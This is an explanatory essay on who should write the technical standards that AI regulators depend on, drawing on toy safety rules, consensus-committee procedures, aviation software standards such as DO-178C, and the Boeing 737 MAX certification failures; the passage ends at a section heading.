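# Who should write the technical standards that AI regulators rely on

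## How a law comes to depend on a privately written standard

A technical standard is a document that specifies how to design, test or manage a product or process. Safety laws usually state a goal and leave the details to standards. Private committees write many of these standards, and the regulated industry often does most of the work. Toy makers, power companies and aircraft manufacturers all operate under rules made this way.

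Governments are still deciding how to regulate frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, which a small number of companies make. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that cover transparency, incident reporting and safety frameworks, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. A safety framework is a developer's published account of how it tests for severe risks and what it does when a model crosses a danger threshold. Under California's law, SB 53, companies design their own risk practices and government bodies check the companies' claims. Ziosi (2026) notes in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, that the companies hold much of the relevant expertise. The senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published principles in October that include a federal role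 in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). The European Union has handed much of the detail of its AI Act to a standards committee. Whichever approach governments choose, somebody has to write down what counts as an adequate test or safeguard.

### Writing, checking, enforcing

Different bodies can write a standard, check whether a product or company meets it, and act against those that fall short. For American toys, a committee at ASTM, a private standards organisation, writes the safety standard, known as F963. Independent laboratories test the toys, and makers and importers certify that they comply. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), a federal agency, decides which laboratories may do the testing and enforces the standard, as CPSC's *Toy Safety* explains.

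Officials call checking a product against a standard "conformity assessment". OMB (2016), the White House's Office of Management and Budget, uses the term for anything from a laboratory test to a maker's own declaration, and leaves agencies free to choose among them. A toy may harm a child because the standard allowed too much noise or too small a part, or because a laboratory passed a toy that should have failed. Only the first is a fault in the standard, though bad checking can make a good standard look bad. A federal office that tested AI systems would still need standards to test against, so creating such an office would not settle who should write them.

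### Four routes from private text to public force

The most direct route is incorporation by reference, in which a law or regulation cites a private document and so makes it binding. Congress did this for toys in 2008, and ASTM's toy standard, F963, has bound toy makers since February 2009. A regulation normally cites one dated edition of a standard, and the agency has to amend the regulation to adopt a newer one. Under the 2008 law, a new edition of F963 can take effect without any action by the agency. ASTM notifies the CPSC of the new edition, which becomes law after 180 days unless the CPSC finds, within the first 90, that the revision does not improve safety.

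The CPSC has used this veto, though sparingly. CPSC's *Safety Standard Mandating ASTM F963 for Toys* (2024) reports that in 2017 the agency rejected a clause that ASTM had added without a ballot, and that in effect exempted push and pull toys from an 85-decibel sound limit. The agency asked for comments on the 2023 edition, received two, and voted 4–0 to let the text take effect. One commenter, a testing company, thought the rules on expanding materials could be stricter. Agency staff were already working on water beads, which swell and can block a child's gut, and the agency later issued its own standard for them alongside ASTM's (CPSC, 2025).

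A regulator can also leave firms a choice by announcing that it will accept a private standard as one way of meeting its rule, known as an acceptable means of compliance. The US workplace rule on safety goggles comes close to this. Employers may buy goggles that conform to a listed private standard, or show that other goggles protect at least as well. OMB recommends that agencies consider such alternatives whenever they write a consensus standard into a rule. The choice still favors the listed standard, because a firm that uses another method has to prove that the method meets the rule.

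The European Commission asks a European standards body for a standard to support a particular law. Once the Commission has cited this "harmonised standard", products that follow it have a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities assume they meet the law's requirements. A European toy maker can vouch for its own toy if it follows the cited standards in full; otherwise, an outside body must examine the toy. The AI Act also uses this presumption. In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi, who interviewed 50 specialists in AI standards, describe the European standards as "de facto mandatory" even though no company has a legal duty to follow them.

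The fourth route, used in finance, is the self-regulatory organisation (SRO), a private body, usually funded by industry, that writes and enforces binding rules under a government supervisor. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) writes and enforces such rules for American brokers, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it. FINRA's old day-trading rule, as Bloomberg Law's *SEC Approves Plan Removing Day-Trading Limit for Investors* (2026) describes it, restricted customers who often bought and sold within a single day and held less than $25,000 in their accounts. FINRA proposed to replace the rule and later amended its proposal, according to the text of the SEC's order in the Federal Register (2026). The SEC approved the change on April 14, according to FINRA (2026). This change went through an order from the supervisor, whereas the toy committee can change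 the law without one. The new rule took effect on June 4, though a later notice from FINRA (2026) gives brokers who need more time until October 2027.

### Inside a consensus committee

Most of the private texts that laws come to depend on through the first three routes are written by consensus standards bodies, whose committees of interested parties follow rules on balance, comment, voting and appeal. In the United States, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private body, sets the common rules (ANSI 2025), accredits standards writers and approves their texts as American National Standards.

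When a standards body proposes a standard, it notifies ANSI, which announces the project, and outsiders have 30 days to comment. If someone objects in writing that the project duplicates or conflicts with an existing standard, the body must arrange a meeting with the parties concerned before it releases a draft for public comment. The outcome does not bind the body.

A small working group then usually produces the draft, and a larger voting committee, the "consensus body", decides on it. ANSI's rules apply mainly to the consensus body, which must be open to anyone with a direct and material interest. The standards body may not require voters to belong to any organisation. Each member belongs to an interest category, normally that of their employer or sponsor. The categories must include at least producer, user and general interest. For safety standards, the traditional test of balance is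 that no category holds more than a third of the seats. A committee that is out of balance only has to look for more members, and nobody checks whether one interest dominated the work unless an interested party complains in writing.

The draft goes out for public comment, as does any later change of substance, and then the committee votes. ANSI lets each body set its own threshold, and gives as an example a rule that a majority of members must take part, counting abstentions, and that two-thirds of the votes for or against must be in favour. Under this rule, one group can control the vote on a balanced committee if too few other members take part. If a committee of 30 is writing a safety standard, manufacturers can hold at most ten seats under the traditional cap. When everyone votes yes or no, a text needs 20 votes, so the manufacturers can neither pass one alone nor block one that all the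 others want. But if only the ten manufacturers and six others take part, and four of those six abstain, only 12 votes count and the manufacturers have more than the eight needed to pass a text.

The standards body must try to resolve each objection submitted with a negative vote or in public comment, and must tell the objector in writing what it decided and why. Unresolved objections go back to the whole committee, whose members may change their votes.

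The objector can then appeal, first to the standards body and later to ANSI, but is only guaranteed an appeal on procedure. Someone who thinks a noise limit is ten decibels too high can complain that the committee never properly considered the point, but has no right to have an appeal panel rule on the limit itself.

### Why American agencies start from the private text

The *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995*, which President Clinton signed in March 1996, requires U.S. federal agencies to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies to carry out their policy objectives. Agencies must also consult those bodies and, where the public interest and their budgets allow, help draft the standards. An agency may decline to use a private standard that would conflict with the law or be "otherwise impractical", but its head must then send an explanation to the Office of Management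 and Budget, which reports these explanations to Congress every year. An agency that adopts the private standard does not have to send one. The Department of Energy describes the policy as changing the executive branch from a developer of its own standards to a customer for standards developed by others.

OMB's instructions for applying this policy are in Circular A-119, which predates the act and was last revised in 2016. A body qualifies as a voluntary consensus body if its process has openness, balance, due process, an appeals process, and consensus, which OMB defines as general agreement but not necessarily unanimity. The policy's stated aims are to save the government the cost of writing standards, draw on private expertise, and promote trade and competition. The policy is still in use. DOE's *OMB A119 Federal Participation Activities* (2026) contains the department's templates and archives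 for its annual reports.

An agency with good reasons has a great deal of room to depart from the preference for consensus standards. OMB's definition of "impractical" covers any standard that would be inadequate, ineffectual or less useful than another. Under the act, the agency also sets the policy objective, and the committee decides only how to meet it. Where no suitable consensus standard exists, as is still largely true of tests for the most advanced AI models, an agency may borrow a text from outside the consensus system, ask a standards body to produce one, or write its own. But the private text is the default, and an agency that wants to depart from it must have staff who can tell that it is inadequate and the will to say so on the record.

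### How to judge who should hold the pen

Whoever writes a standard, the result has to satisfy three demands, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

The test of expertise is whether a standard reflects the best knowledge available and arrives in time to be useful. The evidence includes who drafted it, what specialists outside the committee thought of it, and what investigators concluded if an accident followed. Roberts and Ziosi report that standards at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) take 18 to 36 months, which is slow for AI but quick compared with some regulators. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) summarises a 2022 workshop where speakers said that the US workplace-safety agency can need 10 to 12 years to make a rule. Delay is therefore an argument against a committee only if somebody else would have been faster. Attendance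 may be a harder problem than delay, as Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that several leading AI companies, including OpenAI, were largely absent from the formal committees.

Capture means bending rules or oversight to favour the regulated firms, or some of them over their rivals. Having industry members on a committee does not prove it, since the people who build a product usually know most about how it fails. Better evidence would be a standard weaker than independent specialists advised, with drafts, votes or letters that trace the weakness to the firms that gained from it. A clause that shut out a competitor's product without making anyone safer would also count. Toy standards show why such records matter, because a looser limit can look like capture and still be as safe as the old one. The clause that the CPSC refused in 2017 loosened a limit and skipped a ballot. The 2023 edition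 allows push and pull toys 94 decibels while a child is moving them, up from 85, and the CPSC accepted it as equally safe because a standing toddler's ear is farther from the wheels than the old limit assumed.

Compliance with the rules on balance is weak evidence that capture did not happen. *Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations* (Baron, Contreras and Larouche, 2021) found that "balance" has no generally accepted definition and that standards bodies apply it in very different ways. Participants with equal seats can also differ in how much time they have for the work. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees contrasted people whom large technology companies pay to spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil-society experts who struggle to find five. Others described companies placing experts on several national committees at once, which increases their influence at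 ISO because each country has one vote. Little of this is on the public record, so a lack of documented capture may only reflect missing records.

Democratic legitimacy is the degree to which the people whom a rule binds or protects can influence it, read it, challenge it and hold its writers to account. It matters because the numbers in a standard often depend on judgements that no measurement can settle. The new noise limit for push toys is based partly on the ear height of small children, which can be measured, and partly on a limit that a government institute recommends for workers, adjusted for an assumed hour and a half of play. Whether a worker's limit is good enough for a two-year-old is a judgement. AI standards raise more such questions. One specialist told Roberts and Ziosi that a standard following the American "four-fifths" rule of thumb for detecting discrimination would be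 illegal to apply in Britain.

The evidence for a standard's legitimacy includes whether outsiders could comment and got an answer, whether an official who answers to elected politicians could have refused the text, and whether people can read the rule. Anyone can view F963 free in ASTM's online reading room, but some of the standards it cites are for sale. OMB tells agencies to weigh cost and free access, but says that the lack of any one such feature should not by itself rule a standard out.

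Congress is still arguing over who owns these texts. Under the Pro Codes Act, which four senators reintroduced in March 2026, a standards body would keep its copyright in a standard that a law cites if the public can read it free online. The Office of Senator Chris Coons, in *Senators Coons, Cornyn, colleagues introduce Pro Codes Act* (2026), presents the bill as a gain for public access. The Association of Research Libraries has opposed it, arguing that nobody can own the law, including the standards within it. Some standards bodies also dislike the bill. In ASME's *SDOs, Experts Agree*, the American Welding Society objects that free access would cut into the sales that pay for its committees.

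The three demands can also conflict. Some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees complained that efforts to bring in new participants had slowed the work, because newcomers reopened questions the committee had almost settled. ISO has faster procedures, which let an outside organisation submit its own specification for approval. Roberts and Ziosi warn that these procedures involve less scrutiny and so carry a greater risk of capture.

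## Aviation: how industry committees write what the FAA accepts

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes its own safety rules for aircraft but leaves most of the engineering methods for meeting them to committees, where manufacturers do much of the work. It usually recognises these methods as acceptable means of compliance without making them compulsory. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has called for FAA-style rules for AI, so this section traces one aviation requirement down to its technical details to show which parts the FAA wrote.

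### From a phrase in the law to a line of code

Ground spoilers are panels on top of an aircraft's wings that rise after touchdown. They reduce the wings' lift, putting the aircraft's weight on its wheels so the brakes can grip. If they all rose a few seconds before landing, the aircraft could hit the ground hard enough to kill people. The FAA's rule for large aircraft, 14 CFR 25.1309, requires that catastrophic failures like this be "extremely improbable" and that no single fault be able to cause one.

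The rule contains no figure, but the FAA gives one in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular that offers guidance without the force of law. It defines "extremely improbable" as a probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less, averaged over all the hours that aircraft of that type will ever fly. The figure goes back to the British government's regulation of Concorde in the 1960s. Regulators roughly estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that failures of aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That gave a ceiling of one in ten million per flight hour for all system failures together. Checking the combined probability of every possible failure proved impractical, so for convenience the regulators assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share of the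 total, which comes to one in a billion.

Suppose a manufacturer sells 2,000 aircraft of one type and each flies for 60,000 hours, for a total of 120 million hours. A failure whose probability is exactly at the limit then has about an 11 percent chance of happening at least once in the life of the type. If the aircraft actually had 100 such potential failures, all at the limit, the expected number of catastrophes across the fleet would be 12. The FAA warns that its figures are not accident targets, and that a calculation alone is not enough if experience suggests that the failure can happen.

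Calculations like this suit parts that break, because engineers can measure how often a valve sticks. Software does not wear out. A programming mistake is in the code from the first day and causes harm whenever certain inputs trigger it. Testing also cannot establish such a low failure rate. To show with 95 percent confidence that a program fails less than once in a billion hours, testers would need to run it for about three billion hours without a failure, which would take more than 340,000 years on one machine. The FAA adds that for complex systems, engineers may not even be able to list all the states that a full test would have to cover.

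The industry's answer is "development assurance", which means controlling how people specify, build and check a system so that they are likely to find their mistakes, and keeping the evidence. SAE International, an engineering society, publishes the method for whole aircraft and their systems as ARP4754. Engineers work out what would happen if each function failed, and assign the function a level from A to E based on the worst result. Spoilers get level A if their failure could bring down an airliner. Where two independent parts would both have to go wrong to cause the crash, designers may build each to level B.

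For software, the level then determines how much of another document, DO-178C, applies. The American body RTCA wrote it with its European counterpart, EUROCAE. DO-178C sets objectives for planning, writing, reviewing and testing software, and describes the evidence needed to show that each has been met.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour | DO-178C objectives |
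|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: several deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | One in a billion | 71 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew that can no longer cope reliably | One in ten million | 69 |
| C | Major: possible injuries and much more work for the crew | One in 100,000 | 62 |
| D | Minor: slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | One in 1,000 | 26 |
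| E | None | No limit | 0 |

Level A has only two more objectives than level B, but it requires someone other than the author to verify 30 objectives, compared with 18 at level B. The probabilities in the table are for failure of the whole function, and engineers do not calculate a separate one for its software. Nobody has shown that meeting 71 objectives produces software that fails less than once in a billion hours. The committees used their judgement to match the objectives to the probabilities.

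### One decision, four tests

One of the two extra objectives at level A concerns how thoroughly the tests exercise each decision in the code. A simplified program for the spoilers might raise them if the pilot has armed them and the wheels are either spinning or bearing the aircraft's weight. These three yes-or-no conditions have eight possible combinations, and each further condition doubles the number. NASA advises its own software engineers that running every combination is often impractical.

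DO-178C instead requires "modified condition/decision coverage" at level A. The tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself while the others stay the same. For the spoilers, four tests are enough:

| Test | Armed (A) | Wheels spinning (B) | Weight on wheels (C) | Spoilers rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
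| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Only the arming changes between tests 1 and 2, and the result changes with it, which shows that the program responds to whether the pilot armed the spoilers. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for the spinning wheels, and tests 3 and 4 for the weight. If a programmer had typed "and" instead of "or", the spoilers would stay down in test 1, exposing the mistake. Level B only requires that the decision come out both true and false. Two tests can achieve that, one with every condition true and one with every condition false, and the faulty program would pass both. Level A can still take far fewer tests than trying every combination, and the gap grows quickly as conditions are added. Ten conditions have 1,024 combinations, but level A can need as few as 11 tests.

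Engineers write their tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests exercise. Code that no test exercises may mean that they forgot a test, that a requirement is missing, or that nobody asked for that code. This process doesn't help if a requirement is itself wrong, because software that meets the requirement will pass the tests. In 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw on a wet runway, with one main landing gear touching down well before the other. The wheels slid on the water, and for about nine seconds the computers kept the spoilers down, as the designers had specified. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and two people died.

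### Who wrote DO-178C, and what the regulators kept

A joint committee of RTCA and EUROCAE worked from 2005 until late 2011 on DO-178C, which replaced an edition from 1992. Its two chairmen came from the engine maker Pratt & Whitney and from Airbus. Specialists from the FAA and from EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, worked alongside engineers from aircraft makers and their suppliers. RTCA is a private organisation, but at that time it was also a federal advisory committee, so it had to hold open meetings. According to *What is DO-178C?* by AdaCore, a company that sells programming tools to the industry, a major part of the effort went into three supplements on newer techniques, such as generating code automatically from a model of the system.

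The regulators then had to decide whether to accept the text. EASA opened a consultation in August 2012 and, according to its summary, received 122 comments from five national authorities, the FAA, professional bodies and companies. The FAA recognised the text in July 2013, about 19 months after RTCA issued it. Both agencies then spent two years working with American and European industry associations on the guidance now in force, Aviation Today (2017) reported.

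That guidance is the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017). A manufacturer need not use DO-178C, but one that does must follow it in all applicable respects. The FAA can ask for any of the data behind a claim of compliance. It can also override the committee on the most sensitive point, how dangerous a system has to be to need each level, because any answer the agency publishes for a particular rule takes precedence over the one in DO-178C. The FAA also allows established firms to keep using the 1992 edition for new software if their processes have no known deficiencies and meet several other conditions.

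As with workplace goggles, the recognised method has an advantage over alternatives. Under EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017), the European counterpart of the FAA's guidance, an alternative must be as safe as the recognised method, and EASA must approve it separately for each product.

EUROCAE's *Technical Work Programme* (2025) says that industry, other stakeholders and the standards body together define how to comply with a regulation, so that they "effectively write the AMC", the acceptable means of compliance. The FAA is a full member of EUROCAE, so it has a say in the drafting as well as the final decision. The chairs of EUROCAE's groups come largely from industry. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists people from Airbus and Safran as heads of the group that works with SAE on ARP4754, and people from Airbus and Thales as heads of the group on AI. A council approves each document for publication.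 The members elect the council from candidates nominated by full members. EUROCAE has 12 staff and draws on about 5,000 outside experts.

The committee that wrote DO-178C kept the expensive test criterion at level A, which is some evidence that manufacturers did not use their position to weaken the rules. Many developers had objected to the criterion. In a survey from the time of the 1992 edition, reported by Hayhurst and Veerhusen in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, many called it difficult and its cost exorbitant. Government and industry had also worked together to make it usable. People from NASA, the FAA, Boeing and the equipment maker Rockwell Collins wrote *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001).

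Expensive rules can also protect established firms from newcomers. EUROCAE reports that drone makers and start-ups struggle to interpret DO-178C and to turn its objectives into engineering work. No record suggests that anyone wrote the text to keep them out, and some of the difficulty may come from how demanding the job is. Still, most of the people who wrote it worked for organisations that already knew how to comply. In 2023 EUROCAE set up a separate group, chaired by people from Garmin and the German aerospace research centre, to write a lighter standard. The group published a draft for some drone operations in July 2026, in EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-356* (2026).

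Passengers have little part in this process. Anyone may comment on a EUROCAE draft, though non-members have to register first, and the FAA consults the public on its rules. But the comments come mostly from people with a professional interest, and RTCA, EUROCAE and SAE sell their finished documents. A passenger who wanted to know how thoroughly a manufacturer had tested the spoiler software would have to buy the standard, and still could not see the manufacturer's evidence, which is confidential.

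### Small aircraft: a shorter rule and more ASTM standards

Part 23, the rules for small aircraft, covers those with up to 19 passenger seats. It used to prescribe many design details. For example, a single-engine aircraft generally had to be able to fly as slowly as 61 knots without stalling. In 2017 the FAA replaced much of this detail with goals. A typical one, *14 C.F.R. § 23.2510*, requires "a logical and acceptable inverse relationship" between the probability of a failure and its severity. It also repeats the demand that catastrophic failures be extremely improbable, again without giving a figure.

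A manufacturer must now use a method that the FAA accepts to show that it has met each goal. ASTM, the private body that also writes the American toy standard, set up a committee called F44 to supply such methods. The FAA accepted a first set in 2018, with its own changes to some of them. The FAA has more control over these standards than the Consumer Product Safety Commission has over the toy standard. A new edition of the toy standard becomes law unless the commission objects in time, whereas manufacturers cannot rely on a new ASTM aircraft standard until the FAA accepts it.

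Supporters hoped that the change would bring safer equipment into small aircraft sooner and at lower cost. Accident figures are little help in judging whether it has, because most small aircraft flying in the United States are decades old and met the earlier rules. Designers have begun to put advanced or complex technology into the simplest aircraft, which are exempt from development assurance. ASTM's *WK98413* (2026), a work item opened in March, describes this as a possible gap that regulators had identified, and the committee has put a revision to a ballot. The gap opened under rules meant to keep up with technology, but those rules also let the committee start repairing it without waiting for the FAA to amend the law.

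The regulators are therefore asking for more assurance in some light aircraft while EUROCAE works on requiring less in others. Both disputes arise because the amount of evidence required depends on the category of aircraft as well as on the danger. EUROCAE notes that software whose failure would be catastrophic must meet level A on a large airliner but may need to meet only level C on many small aircraft. For the simplest small aircraft, the FAA used the Concorde arithmetic with different numbers. Fatal accidents in poor visibility happened about once in 10,000 hours, systems caused about a tenth of them, and the agency assumed ten ways to fail, which gives one in a million hours for each. This lets owners afford equipment that would be too expensive at airliner prices and that helps pilots avoid much more common kinds of accident.

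### Seven years on a machine-learning standard

DO-178C took more than six years, even though it revised a method that already worked. Machine learning is a harder problem for the industry, and its committees' work on it shows how fast they move when the technology is new.

DO-178C assumes that people can trace each piece of code to a requirement, and back again. In a neural network, training sets the values of thousands or millions of numbers, and no engineer can point to the requirement that a given number serves. In June 2019, SAE announced G-34, a committee on AI in aviation (SAE International, 2019), which joined forces with a EUROCAE group, WG-114. The group's terms of reference gave it six months to produce its first report, on where existing standards fell short. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) appeared in April 2021, nearly two years after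 the work began.

The standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324, is still a draft. More than seven years after it started, the committee has published a statement of the problem and a list of definitions. Its 24th plenary meeting, in December 2023, drew about 40 people in Brazil and more than 100 online, according to SAE Update (2024). SAE's first ballot ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA that August, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's annual report later gave the third quarter of 2026, and its *WG-114* page now gives December 31, 2026.

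The first edition will also be narrow. It covers supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples with known answers, and only models that stop learning before they enter service. It leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, a method that frontier AI developers now use heavily. It also leaves out security and human factors (how pilots and controllers will behave with the system), though subgroups are working on both. The standard excludes software above level C, which in an airliner rules out any function whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic. The limit is less strict in a light aircraft, where level C can be enough for a function whose failure would kill people.

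Within these bounds, the committee had to invent a replacement for tracing code to requirements. Under the draft, developers set requirements for the data, the training process and the model's performance, and confine the model to a defined unit that can be treated like any other component in the rest of the aircraft's safety analysis. Safety then depends largely on how often the model is wrong and how much error the aircraft can tolerate. This can work for a level C function, but at level A it would bring back the problem that DO-178C avoids, because nobody can run enough tests to show an error rate of one in a billion.

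EASA has moved faster than the committee on paper, but its concept papers do not have to satisfy everyone who would build to them. Its technical guidance in these papers had reached reinforcement learning by the consultation on a proposed third issue. EASA is also writing regulations. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* describes a first proposal that includes unsupervised learning, in which the examples come without answers, and that EASA plans to extend later to reinforcement learning and generative AI. The proposal refers to the committee's unfinished draft for some of the detail.

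The delay has done less harm in aviation than it would elsewhere, because it falls on the manufacturer. Until a recognised method exists, a manufacturer that wants to use machine learning in a safety function has to agree on one with the regulator case by case, and the aircraft does not carry passengers until it has. Companies can release an AI model to the public without that approval, so if a standard for frontier AI took seven years, the models would be in use throughout.

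### How much credit the committees can take

Airliner travel has become far safer since the 1960s, the same decades in which the committees wrote their methods. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) draw lessons for AI from aviation and nuclear power, where they judge that industry consortia were key to better safety. They chose these industries partly for that success, so their cases cannot show how often similar arrangements fail. Within aviation, practically every maker of large airliners follows DO-178 and ARP4754, so nobody can compare their aircraft with modern ones built another way.

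Over the same period, engines also became more reliable, pilots trained in better simulators, and regulators required equipment that warns crews of high ground and other aircraft. Manufacturers and airlines also face lawsuits after a crash. The FAA does not rely on the standards alone, since it has to certify each type of aircraft. But it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking, an arrangement that came under scrutiny after the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

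Aviation also has independent investigators, who publish what went wrong and recommend changes. Their recommendations do change the rules, but this can happen very slowly. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which revised 25.1309 and related rules, addressed four recommendations from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American accident investigator. Two, from 1999, concerned jammed or faulty flight controls and followed the 1994 crash of a Boeing 737 near Pittsburgh, which killed 132 people. Another, from 2002, followed the crash of an Alaska Airlines aircraft carrying 88 people, caused by a worn-out part in its tail. The fourth, made in 2014 after a battery fire on a Boeing 787, was that manufacturers should justify the assumptions behind their safety calculations.

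Most of that delay came after the industry's experts had finished their work. The FAA had asked an advisory committee of outside specialists to work out consistent requirements, and the committee's working group reported in May 2010. EASA adopted the group's recommendations in January 2020. The FAA proposed its own version in December 2022 and completed it in August 2024, more than 14 years after the report and 25 years after the first NTSB recommendation. In the meantime, the FAA set special conditions for individual new aircraft designs, and manufacturers did some of the inspections voluntarily. The agency can act much sooner when an existing type proves dangerous, by ordering the owners to fix it.

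The accident record also supports the FAA's probability figures. The FAA acknowledges that these figures have not changed since Concorde, and defends them by saying that aircraft designed to meet them, and to tolerate single failures, have remained acceptably safe in service. The figures were weakly derived, but decades of flights by known types of aircraft, with investigators examining the failures, have made up for that. The same experience supports the level A objectives, whose connection with any failure rate rests on judgement. A committee writing thresholds for frontier AI today could make similar judgements, but would have no comparable service record for checking whether they were good enough.

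## The Boeing 737 MAX: was the fault in the standards or in the checking?

Two almost new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed less than five months apart, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. The FAA had certified the type in March 2017, and Boeing had chosen to follow ARP4754A, the then-current edition of the industry's method for developing aircraft systems. In both crashes, a new flight-control software function, MCAS, pushed the nose down in response to a false sensor reading. If the industry's method was too weak to prevent this, the case counts against letting industry write standards. But Boeing's employees had also done much of the FAA's checking, which is a separate power from writing standards.

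### Employees who act for the regulator

Federal law lets the FAA delegate examinations and tests to qualified private people. Under Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), the agency authorises a company to run a unit of company employees who make findings on the FAA's behalf. For example, an employee in the unit might read a colleague's safety analysis and decide, for the FAA, that it satisfies the rule on catastrophic failures. The company pays the unit's salaries, and FAA policy requires it to protect the unit's members from undue pressure. The FAA can keep any decision for itself.

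To get a weak standard through a committee, Boeing would have to persuade rivals, suppliers and the regulators' own specialists, and the FAA could still reject the text. Far fewer people have to accept a weak finding that one aircraft meets the standard, and the evidence for it stays confidential.

Most aviation regulators delegate some of their work. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, accepts this as long as the regulator stays closely involved. Boeing's unit for delegated work had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that supervised it had 45, including 24 engineers, and assigned two technical staff to each Boeing programme. The office also had to make the findings that the FAA had not delegated.

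### MCAS, before and after the redesign

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up when the wings met the air at a steep angle. MCAS countered this by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It worked only with the autopilot off and the flaps up, and it relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle of the oncoming air. Pilots could reverse it with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor still showed a steep angle five seconds later, MCAS would act again.

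Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", according to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (September 2019). A "catastrophic" rating would have set a far stricter limit on failures and ruled out dependence on a single sensor. For less common flight conditions, Boeing used the rating "hazardous", which has a limit of one failure in ten million flight hours. But it put the chance of being in those conditions at one in 1,000, so MCAS itself could fail as often as once in 10,000 hours. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the one-in-1,000 figure came from an FAA flight-test guide, where it was meant to help select test flights.

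The "major" rating depended on pilots stopping the malfunction quickly. Boeing assumed they would respond correctly within four seconds, one to recognise the problem and three to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so the stabiliser would move about 1.1 degrees in that time, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily correct.

The four seconds came from FAA guidance for test flights. It told test pilots to wait three seconds after recognising a failure before correcting it, to allow for the slower response of an ordinary crew. Manufacturers then used the figure to predict how ordinary crews would respond. The review team found no study that supported it. The three seconds dated back to at least 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. A NASA study of airline pilots had found much longer response times, even for events the pilots expected. Yet the FAA asked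 manufacturers to justify their assumed recognition time only if it was under one second.

In a simulator in November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and found the result "catastrophic", according to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Boeing recorded the result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The committee's staff found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA, and no rule required it to.

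In March 2016, after flight tests showed that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at low speed, Boeing's managers approved a stronger version of MCAS that could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, up from 0.6. A full movement took about nine seconds, so a crew that did not interrupt it would face more than twice the displacement Boeing had calculated for four seconds.

The NTSB reports that Boeing's pilots tried the stronger version in a simulator and kept the "major" rating. They did not simulate the sensor failure itself, which would also have set off a shaking control column and warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Boeing did not revise its written safety analysis because it considered high speed the critical case. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the analysis covered the software requirements only up to revision C, while the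 aircraft entered service with revision E.

Hours after the managers approved the redesign, Boeing asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' operations manual. The FAA officials who agreed learned of the redesign only after the first crash. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee points to a financial motive for playing the system down. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines, which had 200 firm orders, a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required pilots of the previous model to train in a simulator before flying the MAX. In 2013 a group of Boeing employees had planned to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing function, because calling it a "new function" might lead to more certification work and training.

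Boeing replied that it had told the FAA about MCAS repeatedly, by name, and had called it new. This is compatible with the review team's account that the information reached separate groups at the FAA in fragments. The certification documents did not make clear which sensor MCAS relied on or how far it could move the stabiliser.

On the Indonesian flight, one sensor read about 20 degrees too high, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes before the pilots lost control. A different crew had the same fault in the same aircraft the day before. They landed safely after a third pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told them how to cut power to the stabiliser. The Ethiopian crew also cut the power, but the aircraft was already so far out of trim that they had to keep pulling back on the controls. The flight data suggest that they restored the power shortly before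 the crash, and MCAS then pushed the nose down again.

### Three kinds of fault

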